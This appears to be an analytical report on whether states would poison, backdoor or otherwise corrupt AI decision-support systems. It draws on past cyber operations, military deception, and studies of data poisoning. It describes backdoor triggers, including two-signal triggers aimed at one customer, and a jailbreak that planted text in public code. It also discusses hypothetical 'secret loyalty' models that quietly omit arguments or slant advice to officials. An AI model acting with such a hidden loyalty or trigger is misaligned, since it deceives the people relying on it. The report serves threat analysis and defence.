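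The origin of fast16 is less certain than Stuxnet's. A leaked collection of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency mentions it, and SecurityWeek reports evidence that the United States may have developed it. According to Zero Day, the United States, Israel or another US ally likely developed it. David Albright, a nuclear weapons specialist quoted by Zero Day, thinks the target was Iran but can't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Nobody has shown publicly how long fast16 took to prepare, how it got into its target or whether it misled any weapons designers.

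### Triton's attack on safety controllers

In 2017 intruders installed malware called Triton on a Saudi refinery's safety controllers, which shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. In March 2022 US prosecutors announced charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The prosecutors allege that he and his accomplices designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while its safety system appeared to work normally.

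Gladkikh hasn't stood trial, but the attribution is fairly firm, because the security company FireEye linked the institute to the intrusion in 2018 and the US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020. It is much less clear why a Russian institute would want to endanger a Saudi refinery.

According to FireEye, the intruders spent almost a year in the victim's networks before they reached the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Their software then malfunctioned and caused a fault in the controllers, which shut the refinery down twice, as designed. The investigation that followed exposed Triton before it had caused an explosion or a leak.

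### Missing records at Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016 thieves used the computers of Bangladesh's central bank to send 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders went through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The New York Fed carried out five. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. A bank noticed a misspelt name and stopped another $20 million on its way to Sri Lanka.

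The thieves had to deceive two sets of people. The New York staff received genuine-looking orders from a real customer's system. To keep the Bangladeshi staff from noticing, the thieves used software that analysts at the defence company BAE Systems later examined. It deleted records of the transfers from the bank's SWIFT database and doctored the confirmations sent to the bank's printer. The thieves also struck just before a weekend, which gave them several days to move the money.

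In an affidavit supporting the 2018 US charges against the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok, an FBI agent traced the intrusion to emails that a supposed job applicant sent to bank employees in early 2015, which means the thieves prepared for about a year. The agent also connected the theft to other North Korean operations through shared code, email accounts and internet addresses. No court has tested this evidence at trial, and North Korea denies involvement, but the attribution is among the better documented ones.

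The thieves falsified records to protect a theft, as Stuxnet's makers falsified readings to protect their sabotage. The false information would have been useless to the attackers if they had not also controlled the payment orders or the valves.

### The false Associated Press tweet

By contrast, the hackers who falsely announced explosions at the White House in April 2013 controlled only one Twitter account. The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. In 2016 US prosecutors charged two of its members with offences that included a hoax about a terrorist attack. There is therefore better evidence of who belonged to the group than of how far the Syrian government directed it.

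Associated Press staff received a convincing phishing email less than an hour before the tweet. The hackers may have spent longer preparing, but nothing suggests that they needed months. This small effort briefly erased the $136 billion in market value mentioned earlier. Share prices recovered within minutes, once the agency and the White House had denied the story.

Traders and journalists blamed automated trading, which probably did speed up the fall. But the public evidence doesn't show how much of the selling came from programs responding to the news, programs responding to falling prices, or human traders who saw the tweet. There is also no public sign that the hackers had bet on a fall, so they seem to have moved the market without profiting.

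### Trusted software from SolarWinds and XZ Utils

People also decide which software to install, usually by trusting its maker. SolarWinds, an American company, sells software for managing computer networks. Intruders had access to its systems by September 2019. They first tested whether they could add harmless code to the product unnoticed, then began adding a backdoor in February 2020.

According to the security company CrowdStrike, the intruders used a program that waited until SolarWinds' computers were assembling the product, swapped one source file for a doctored version, and then put the original back. A programmer who checked the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the update with its own certificate, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, starting in March 2020.

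The intruders went on to spy on only about 0.6% of the 18,000. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, after the intruders broke into its own network. In April 2021 the US government formally attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denies responsibility.

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor gained control of the software by winning its maintainer's trust, without having to break into anything. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in nearly every version of the Linux operating system, and one tired volunteer maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, possibly belonging to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed him to share control. He did,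 and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given the attacker access to a vast number of servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later because logging in to a test machine took roughly half a second longer than it should have. By then only a few versions of Linux, mostly test versions, had included the doctored release. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. More than two years of patient work suggests that a state was responsible, but this is an inference from the effort and doesn't indicate which government.

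### Who has shown the patience to falsify

| Operation | Likely actor and strength of attribution | Known preparation | What was false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, 2005 | United States, Israel or an ally; tentative | Unknown | Results of simulations | Unknown |
| Stuxnet, 2007–2010 | United States, probably with Israel; strong but not admitted | From 2005 | Pressure readings | Perhaps a two-year delay |
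| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Syrian Electronic Army; strong | Possibly less than a day | A news report | A market fall lasting minutes |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | North Korea; strong | About a year | Payment records | $81 million stolen |
| Triton, 2017 | Russian state institute; fairly strong | Almost a year or more | A safety system's apparent condition | Two shutdowns, then discovery |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia's SVR; strong | At least six months | Contents of an update | Spying on about 110 organisations |
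| XZ Utils, 2024 | Unknown | More than two years | A contributor's identity and a software release | Discovery before wide use |

The United States, Russia and North Korea have probably all spent months or years on an operation that involved falsifying something. The Syrian hackers were just as willing to falsify information but showed no comparable patience. Their case shows that an attacker can succeed without being in the top of RAND's five classes if a trusted source is badly protected and the victims react quickly.

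China-linked groups have shown that they can get into important networks and stay there, but they have mostly used that access to spy. AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* (2025) describes how they entered a company's network in April 2024 and could still get in 17 months later. *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments* (Lyngaas, 2025) reports that hackers got into the US Treasury through an outside supplier and reached the committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security and can block them.

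A government whose companies want to buy American land or businesses would have a reason to alter that committee's files. The officials who spoke to Lyngaas described theft and were working out which documents the hackers had seen. China denies involvement in both cases. American and Canadian agencies warn that hackers with such long-term access could turn to sabotage, which would require a new aim more than new skills.

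Only two of the seven operations depended entirely on somebody believing false information about the world. fast16 would have achieved nothing unless weapons designers trusted the false results it produced, and the tweet would have achieved nothing unless traders believed it. SolarWinds and XZ Utils deceived people about software to get access to their computers. The other three operations used false information to conceal or enable something else. These cases are therefore better evidence that attackers will lie to control-room operators or bank clerks to hide what they are doing than that they will put effort into operations whose main aim is to mislead a decision-maker.

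### Why theft and spying are more common

James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in February 2015 that most public discussion of cyber threats had concerned stolen information and blocked access. He said attackers might in future alter information instead, and that this would impair decisions by officials, executives and investors who could no longer trust what they received. The Bangladesh Bank theft came a year later and Triton the year after that, but no wave of such operations has become public since.

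Spying has meanwhile continued on a far larger scale. According to the security company CrowdStrike, one China-connected group had used a single hacking tool against more than 200 organisations by October 2026. The table lists seven falsification operations from almost twenty years. The first number is a count of victims and the second a count of operations, and the table isn't a complete list. But even ten times as many falsifications would come to only 70.

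The true ratio is probably less extreme, because successful falsification is hard to detect. fast16 operated in or around 2005, but researchers didn't explain it publicly until 2026. Somebody uploaded an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, and no antivirus company understood it for years. Stolen data often turns up for sale or in a rival's hands, whereas a false number in an old simulation may go unnoticed forever.

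Still, a spy has good reasons not to falsify documents. He can copy every document he finds and decide later which ones matter, but to change one usefully he has to know who will read it, what they will compare it with and what they will do next. The intelligence behind Stuxnet was so detailed that Langner joked that whoever supplied it might also know the local head of engineering's favourite pizza toppings. Each alteration also risks exposing access that may have taken years to get. A spy who reads a committee's files every week could lose that access for the sake of changing one decision.

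### The breaches of US agencies in 2026

In November 2026 American officials disclosed anonymously that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. The system draws on sources including the internet, commercial satellites and private data brokers, according to the Associated Press' *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026). Cox Media Group's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reported that the breach also affected the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An official said the breach had disrupted no critical capabilities. *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) reported that nobody had yet said who was responsible or how they had got in.

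On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials had become "more confident" that China-linked hackers were responsible. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* summarises the report, which also covers break-ins at the Agriculture Department and at the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to look up fugitives and stolen property.

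The hackers reportedly used Artex, a free tool whose AI agents carry out stages of an attack. A Chinese engineer had released it in July to help organisations test their defences. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* cites an FBI alert that intruders using Artex sometimes gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

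Such tools make existing groups faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cyber defence agency, reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It says the tools increase the speed and number of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. An intruder who reaches a database sooner still has to work out which record to change.

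Much about the breaches remains unproven. The attribution to China comes from unnamed officials, no agency had publicly confirmed it when IANS reported, and the Chinese embassy rejects it. The FBI's alert about Artex doesn't connect the tool to the breaches or the breaches to China. In November, CNN's sources saw no apparent link between the CIA and FBI break-ins, but the December report attributes both to hackers linked to China. Both accounts could be right if separate groups were responsible.

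The Associated Press' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) confirmed an FBI investigation into the apparent hack, but nobody has reported that the hackers changed anything. A former FBI official quoted in Cox Media Group's *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database* (2026) worried less about stolen records than about whether hackers could compromise the records' accuracy. That fear is reasonable, because a deleted warrant could lead an officer to let a wanted man drive away.

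If the officials are right, China-linked hackers could get into systems that American analysts and police rely on. The breaches don't show that the hackers could change the data in those systems as well as read it, or that they wanted to. The New York Times reported that it was unclear whether the intrusions went beyond opportunistic probing.

### Whether old cases mislead about AI

In all these operations the attackers altered ordinary code or data, or typed in false information themselves. Ordinary code follows exact rules. For example, fast16 checked a number and acted if it was above 30. Someone who poisons a model's training data can only supply examples and hope that the model learns such a rule. The model may later act too often, too rarely or not at all. Someone judging by Stuxnet might therefore overestimate what a state could do to a language model.

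That objection is sound for poisoned training data, and experiments support it. The 250 documents that reliably made models produce gibberish haven't been shown to steer a decision. The objection is much weaker for the other routes of attack. An intruder who alters a record that an AI system looks up is doing roughly what the thieves did in Bangladesh. An attacker who replaces a model's weights can test the substitute first, as Stuxnet's makers tested their code, and the test requires a copy of the model rather than centrifuges.

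The older attackers also had less control than their reputation suggests. Stuxnet's pressure attack was so intricate that a small change in the plant's layout could have disabled it, and Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each cascade. The attackers also couldn't switch off the software on infected controllers. Triton was meant to endanger a refinery without being noticed, but it shut the refinery down. A half-second delay exposed the attack on XZ Utils after more than two years of work. Some states will evidently fund operations that may fail, so unreliability alone probably won't deter them from attacking a model.

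A short-lived target might deter attackers from a long operation. The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years getting into software that people had relied on for over a decade. A developer may replace a language model within months, removing whatever an attacker had planted in it. It would make more sense to spend two years becoming a trusted supplier of training data, since each new model would offer another chance.

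Hershkovitz points out that poisoning, unlike most classic cyber operations, doesn't always require access to a protected system. Stuxnet's budget is therefore a poor guide to the minimum cost of corrupting an AI system. Hershkovitz also argues that an adversary could plant behaviour that stays dormant until a crisis. fast16, a dormant program for falsifying information, was built two decades ago, but none of Hershkovitz's four main cases involves anything like it in an AI model.

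A corrupted model may also be harder to detect than the older attacks were. Engineers found Triton because a refinery stopped, and Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because a login was slow. Users of a corrupted model may mistake its wrong answers for ordinary errors, much as the operators at Natanz could mistake sabotage of the centrifuges for routine breakdowns.

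## States that target government, military and intelligence decisions

Decision-support systems gather and rank information for commanders, analysts and officials, who then decide. A commander who once worked from staff reports may now start from a list compiled by software. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that they used AI to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and plan strikes. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, US forces used a system called Maven for targeting decisions, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools.

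A hostile state can feed false data to an AI system while it is in use, or alter the model before anyone installs it. Altering the model could do more lasting damage, but Banerjee and Aarne describe only one real attack on a model, and one researcher carried it out.

### What goes into a target list

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system built on current AI might work. Analysts ask it to find targets in an area. Its AI agents combine intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual troop movements. The system returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. If the target is about to move, the analyst can ask for options that use only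 aircraft already nearby, and the system warns that the bomb those aircraft carry has a larger blast radius.

In this example, people approve every strike with advice from a military lawyer, but only after the software has chosen which of perhaps thousands of possible targets they see. Watson (2026) observes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that commanders keep their formal authority while algorithms increasingly determine which options look feasible in the time available. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover these systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on the mistaken assumption that software that only advises leaves human judgment intact.

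An opponent can plant false information in each of these sources. Anyone with a few social media accounts can invent a troop movement. The opponent can't tamper with the satellite, but he can park dummy vehicles under the trees for it to photograph. If he knows somebody is listening to his radio, he can stage a conversation. Changing a record in a government database is harder because he has to break in first.

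Homeland Security Newswire points out that a system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it takes in more kinds of data. Militaries control their own sensors, but they have an incentive to add commercial and public data that they don't control.

Combining sources can also protect a system. A wooden tank looks right in a photograph but gives off no engine heat and sends no radio signals, so a system that compares all three may reject it. The opponent then has to fake the heat and the signals too, which costs more and gives him more chances to make a mistake.

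Comparing sources helps an opponent who can stage all of them. Suppose each of three sources is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in 1,000 cases, so an analyst can reasonably trust a report that all three confirm. If an opponent stages all three, their errors are no longer independent and that figure does not apply. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to convince German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais. Current AI may be no better at spotting this kind of deception, since many search models readily accepted invented pages that agreed with each other.

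Having a person check an AI system's answer helps only if that person consults different sources from the ones the system used. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems now learn from many of the same sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. An analyst who looks up a doubtful answer may find the same planted claim and take it as confirmation.

### Decoys and jamming

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers. Within a few weeks the decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, each of which cost far more than a decoy.

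Jamming can be just as effective. Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that it hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. At the lower rate, a gunner needs about 17 shells per hit instead of one or two.

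AI has made some weapons less vulnerable to jamming. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones whose pilots hand control to an image model before the drones come within range of Russian jammers. The model locks on to a patch of the camera picture and steers towards it without a radio link. However, a drone that steers by camera can mistake a decoy for a tank.

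Image models can also make mistakes that no sentry would make. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach an AI-equipped robot without being detected. Engineers had spent days training the robot's detection system on Marines walking around. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted across the open ground, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed as a fir tree.

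The engineers could have fixed this by adding examples of somersaults and boxes to the training data, and the Russians presumably became more careful about rocket launchers. Deceptions like these become less effective once the victim notices them, so a state may save its best ones for an important day.

These examples concern weapons and single sensors, so they are weak evidence about a system that compares many sources. An opponent who can't deceive such a system may still be able to overload it. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) warns that a flood of noisy data could leave commanders with a less clear picture than before. The study, which the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's chief scientist, concludes that military AI has no fundamentally new kinds of weakness and that the people who use it are still its most vulnerable part.

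### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The incident became public in September, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the summary in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

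An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that had supplied the original intelligence responded to its questions.

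None of these accounts mentions tampering, so this was apparently a mistake and not an attack. It shows how much could follow from one wrong answer and how easily the answer's origin can be lost. Commanders received a report that looked like any other and treated it as accurate.

A hostile intelligence service could learn from the case. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before, and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets. It isn't clear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The two may differ little, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the government's tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff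 wearing lipstick". If he is right, an attacker can test methods on the public version before using them against the government's.

It would still have been hard to cause this mistake on purpose. An attacker would have had to know which ship the analyst would ask about and get false material into the chatbot's sources. The attacker would also have needed a motive, and China had no obvious interest in having its own ship boarded, though another state might have welcomed a clash between China and the United States. The final check also caught the mistake, though only narrowly.

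Frequent accidental errors would make an attack hard to recognize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools cause 50 serious false reports a year by accident and a hostile intelligence service causes one more. An investigator who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one report was an attack at about 2%, and will probably assume the AI made a mistake. Kunertova expects attacks to become harder to tell from errors as systems become more complex. But the service has added only one false report to the 50 that officers already have to catch. To gain more than it would from random errors, it has to choose the report's subject and timing well.

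### What militaries have published about defeating an opponent's AI

The Russian military theory of reflexive control, which dates from Soviet times, involves giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he makes, apparently of his own free will, the decision you want. Soviet theorists had human commanders in mind. An AI system that reacts in much the same way every time might be easier to control than a person, if the attacker knows how it reacts.

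Chinese writers describe war as a contest between whole systems. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a 2018 study for RAND, Jeffrey Engstrom explains that the Chinese military aims to paralyse an opponent's system, for example by disrupting its flow of information, without having to destroy every unit. Watson writes that decision-support tools are central to what Chinese strategists call "intelligentized warfare". She is describing China's own use of AI, but planners who consider such tools vital to their own forces would presumably regard an enemy's as worth attacking.

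American writers have been more explicit about AI. Goldman and Grossman, one of whom is a strategist at the National Security Agency, want the armed forces to seek "analytic superiority", which they define as using data and models to gain an advantage while degrading or denying an adversary's ability to do the same. They add that an adversary can attack every step from collecting a model's data to putting the finished model into a weapon.

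In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, starting in peacetime. An enemy drone might then mistake American vehicles for something else. He would run such operations under the law on covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. He suggests claiming only that poisoning "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification".

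Both articles express personal opinions, not official doctrine. The Russian and Chinese theories are closer to doctrine but contain little about models. A government with a programme for corrupting foreign AI would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a published manual is weak evidence that no such programme exists.

### Recruiting an insider or working through a supplier

Conti considers a recruited engineer the surest way to poison a rival's model, but the most difficult and dangerous. Someone inside a laboratory, a university or a military contractor can add small distortions over a long period and adjust them when the defences change. Conti mentions that more than 90% of Chinese students who take a doctorate in AI in the United States stay there afterwards, and sees this as an opportunity for American intelligence. China's services can approach the same people. The figure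 is only a measure of how many people either side might approach, and nearly all of them are probably just pursuing a career.

Conti thinks such an operation would be almost impossible to trace. That seems overstated, since developers may keep records of their training data. A recruit also faces a clearer legal risk than an employee who acts alone. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies when a foreign government is involved.

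A state can target the companies that supply a military instead of the military itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, and ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon offers commercial models to its staff through its GenAI.mil platform. An attacker who can't get into a classified network could target the company that makes the model, the contractors who label its data, or the firm that adapts it for military use.

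A commercial model has millions of other users, any of whom might notice odd behavior, so the attacker needs it to misbehave only for the targeted customer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could give a coding agent a backdoor that requires two signals at once, for example signs that the code is American and the name of a particular agency. The developer's tests would be unlikely to contain both.

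Some states may not need to recruit anyone in secret at their own AI companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires Chinese organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. Foreign ministries and armies can protect themselves by not using Chinese models for sensitive work, but this is difficult to ensure because anyone can download some of these models, and a subcontractor might build one into a product without telling the customer.

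An attacker without an insider or a supplier can still try to poison public data. Conti warns that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military AI relies partly on open, commercial and foreign datasets. Goldman and Grossman add that good data on warfare is scarce, which may tempt developers to take what they can find. An opponent could, for instance, publish doctored photographs of its own tanks. But the poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that it would need about as many bad pictures for a small dataset as for a large one, and people can check a small dataset by hand, so scarcity helps the opponent less than one might expect.

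Planted data can also end up in models the attacker did not mean to target. Anyone, including the attacker's own army and its allies, may train on a public photograph or piece of public code.

### Biased answers, backdoors and secret loyalties

What a state could do with an altered model depends on how capable the model is. Banerjee and Aarne describe possibilities ranging from a general political slant, to backdoors, to secret loyalties.

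They worry least about a slant in a model's answers, for instance in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. A slant could do harm if every official used the same model, but the US State Department already has a test that can detect it. Removing a slant is harder than finding it. A developer can rarely trace it to particular documents among trillions of words, and further training may suppress the obvious cases while leaving subtler ones. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so a government that certifies models as unbiased may only be confirming that their answers match its own views.

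A backdoor can have no political content, such as one that makes a drone's model work perfectly until it sees a certain mark painted on a vehicle, and then fail to engage. Banerjee and Aarne think backdoors are already technically feasible. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from a small amount of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did, so better models won't solve the problem if that pattern holds.

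A model with a secret loyalty would not need such a mark. When briefing a minister on a trade dispute, it might leave out the strongest argument against the attacker's position. It might also word the requirements to suit a certain firm when helping to draft a tender for radar equipment.

The attacker might create both kinds of model with the same sort of poisoned data, but a more capable model can infer what its sponsor would want. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models couldn't yet do this. They also doubt whether poisoned web pages could ever produce a loyalty, because it may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows. If so, an attacker would need an insider.

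A secret loyalty has a disadvantage for the attacker too, because a state's interests change and it may have no way to update a model it can no longer reach. A model that learned to obstruct trade talks would keep obstructing them after its sponsor decided it wanted a deal. Intelligence services can recall human agents or give them new orders, so they might well prefer a simple backdoor that does one thing when they trigger it.

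### Two cases involving DeepSeek

Banerjee and Aarne cite one real attack, in which Pliny the Liberator weakened the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model by planting text in public code. If this account is right, one person working alone changed how a leading model behaved.

But R1's safeguards were already weak. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on it, and it refused none of them. A trick that works on such a model might have worked without the planted text. To find out, someone would have to train the same model without that text and compare the two, which only DeepSeek could easily do.

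The planted text also helped the user get answers that DeepSeek wanted to withhold. That is misuse of a model, and it doesn't show that planted text can make a model deceive its own user. The case is therefore better evidence that a stranger's text can get into a training run than that a state could steer an official's decision with planted text.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a test of code written by R1. Its researchers gave the model programming tasks and mentioned irrelevant facts about the customer. Without these facts, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the task was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

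CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws could be a side effect of Chinese rules that require AI models to follow the Party's line. A model trained to treat certain subjects as bad may produce worse work of any kind when they come up. The pattern looks like a backdoor that punishes the Chinese government's critics, but CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had built one. Such a backdoor would also be of little use to a saboteur. Out of 100 programs, it would add about eight with flaws to the 19 that have them anyway, and the saboteur would not know which eight. It would work only if the customer happened to mention Tibet.

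The customer gets worse code whether or not the pattern is deliberate. If ordinary training can produce such a pattern by accident, a deliberate attack is also harder to prove, because a developer accused of sabotage can always say that training caused it.

### Executives as insiders

Security rules for insiders mostly protect a company from its staff, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that its leaders need watching too. A chief executive can often override security controls, has a ready explanation for unusual access, and may influence any inquiry into a complaint. He may want something different from what a foreign state or a disgruntled engineer wants, such as favourable treatment for his company, a policy he believes in, or personal power. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest if one company's models suddenly pull far ahead of the rest.

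Their most useful precedent is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In effect, this was a backdoor with the signal reversed, because the test conditions triggered good behavior instead of bad. The fraud needed many engineers, yet it went on for years, until outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. The need for accomplices therefore protects less than one might hope.

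A small incident at Elon Musk's company xAI shows how a change from inside can reach the public. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. The company said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, but didn't name the person. Users noticed almost at once because the change was crude. A slight change in how a model describes one competitor or one political party could last much longer before anyone noticed.

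Owners of newspapers and social networks already decide what their products favour, often openly. Banerjee and Aarne concede that the line between an editorial policy and enforced loyalty is blurred in human organisations. Secrecy is again a reasonable test. A company can announce that its model has a conservative or progressive outlook without deceiving anyone. But if it sells a ministry a model as a neutral analyst and hides the model's preference, it corrupts every decision the ministry bases on that analysis.

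An executive can also act for a state, willingly or under pressure. An intelligence service that recruits the head of an AI company gets someone with more authority and less supervision than any engineer. But the head of a company also has much more to lose and attracts far more attention.

### What holds states back

A state that corrupts another's military AI risks retaliation in kind. Conti acknowledges that the United States would have to expect similar attacks on its own systems. A country that uses less AI in its armed forces has less to fear from retaliation, so the states best able to corrupt other states' models may have the strongest reasons to hold back.

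The risk also depends on what the attack does. Kunertova concludes from interviews and a workshop that governments will react to the target, the damage and the number of dead, and care much less whether AI was involved. A poisoned model might lead to a diplomatic protest if it sends spare parts to the wrong base, but could lead to war if it sends a missile into a block of flats, because the government that fired the missile would blame whoever had poisoned the model. Conti's advice to use triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations is sensible, but an attacker who can't test the finished model can't be sure that the trigger is as narrow as he intended.

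Uncertainty also makes a backdoor less useful to military planners. Suppose an air force wants to fly past a rival's air defences, and a backdoor in the defence software has an even chance of working. A responsible commander would not send pilots on those odds alone and would also plan to jam the radars. If the jamming is reliable, the backdoor adds little. A backdoor is more useful in an operation that can fail without great loss, such as slowing down a supply system.

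Using a backdoor may also reveal it. If a dozen drones ignore vehicles with the same painted mark, someone will eventually examine the mark, and the developer can then withdraw the model everywhere. The attacker's years of preparation would have helped in only one battle. Because an undiscovered backdoor can still be used later, its owner always has a reason to wait.

A state with the access to corrupt a rival's decision-support system could instead use that access to collect intelligence every day. It could see which questions the rival's analysts ask, which sources they trust and which targets they rank highest, and it might learn of an attack before it begins. Few single falsehoods would be worth the risk of losing that access, so spying usually looks like the better choice in peacetime. This doesn't guarantee the victim's safety, because a state that has read the system for a year also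 knows which false report its users would believe.

Some states might act anyway, because Conti himself believes that an opponent who stops trusting his AI will hesitate or go back to slower human methods. If he is right, an attack can be worthwhile even if the victim discovers it. A state might get part of the benefit by falsely hinting that it had corrupted a model, since the victim would find it very hard to prove that the model was clean.

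These restraints apply mainly to altering models and breaking into systems. They are much weaker for planting false data on a battlefield, because deceiving the enemy is an accepted part of war and using a decoy doesn't reveal any secret access. A country under attack from an air force that chooses its targets with AI already has strong reason to try this, and it needs only plywood for decoys, a radio and a few social media accounts to start.

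## How the threat is estimated, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Nobody knows how many AI-driven decisions attackers corrupt in a year. Analysts can estimate the threat by counting observed attempts, reasoning from comparable past operations, testing AI systems, or asking experts to rate each actor. These methods measure different things, so their results can conflict even when each is applied carefully.

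### Counting observed attempts

Counts of attempts to corrupt AI systems are the most direct evidence that people are trying, but they cover only the places where somebody looked. One example is Google's AI Threat Tracker, a regular report on attackers and AI. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), its third-quarter 2026 edition draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Google's tracking of particular groups and the defences of its own platforms. Google is therefore well placed to notice people who misuse its Gemini model or break into companies that hire Mandiant.

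Google sees less of attackers who run their own models. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* reports from the same edition that spies who had attacked several American hospitals installed a language model on the computers they had broken into. This let them avoid the filters and monitoring of commercial AI companies. Google found out about that group, but others may be doing the same unnoticed.

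A count of attempted attacks can also rise because observers see a larger share of them. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and a security company sees 5% of them, it counts 50. If the company then doubles its customers and sees 10%, it counts 100, even though attackers still make 1,000 attempts a year.

Most counts also leave out what the attempts achieved. Microsoft counted prompts that companies had hidden behind summary buttons, but couldn't say how many later recommendations the prompts changed.

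### Reasoning from past operations

Past operations show what an actor is willing to do. Banerjee and Aarne rate states highly as threats partly because of Stuxnet and Triton. A government that spent years on such an operation probably wouldn't be put off by the effort of poisoning a dataset.

The difficulty is deciding which operations are comparable. In twenty years, only a handful of publicly known operations falsified what a decision-maker saw. Many more tampered with software that other people rely on, and new ones keep appearing. For example, the security company TrendAI (2026) reported that hackers aligned with North Korea had poisoned a widely used software package in the first half of 2026 to reach the developers who used it.

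In the same six months, hackers aligned with Iran tampered with fuel-tank gauges in the United States. TrendAI didn't say in its announcement whether the gauges showed false levels, much as Stuxnet showed operators false readings. An analyst could therefore reasonably count the attack as falsification or leave it out, and with so few cases the choice would noticeably change the estimate.

The known cases are also a poor sample. Several became public only because something went wrong, so operations that worked perfectly may be missing from the record. Methods nobody has tried yet are missing too.

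### Testing systems

Researchers who test AI systems measure how often an attack works when somebody tries it, but not whether anybody will try it. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time does no harm if nobody tries it, while one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would corrupt 10,000 decisions if attackers tried it ten million times.

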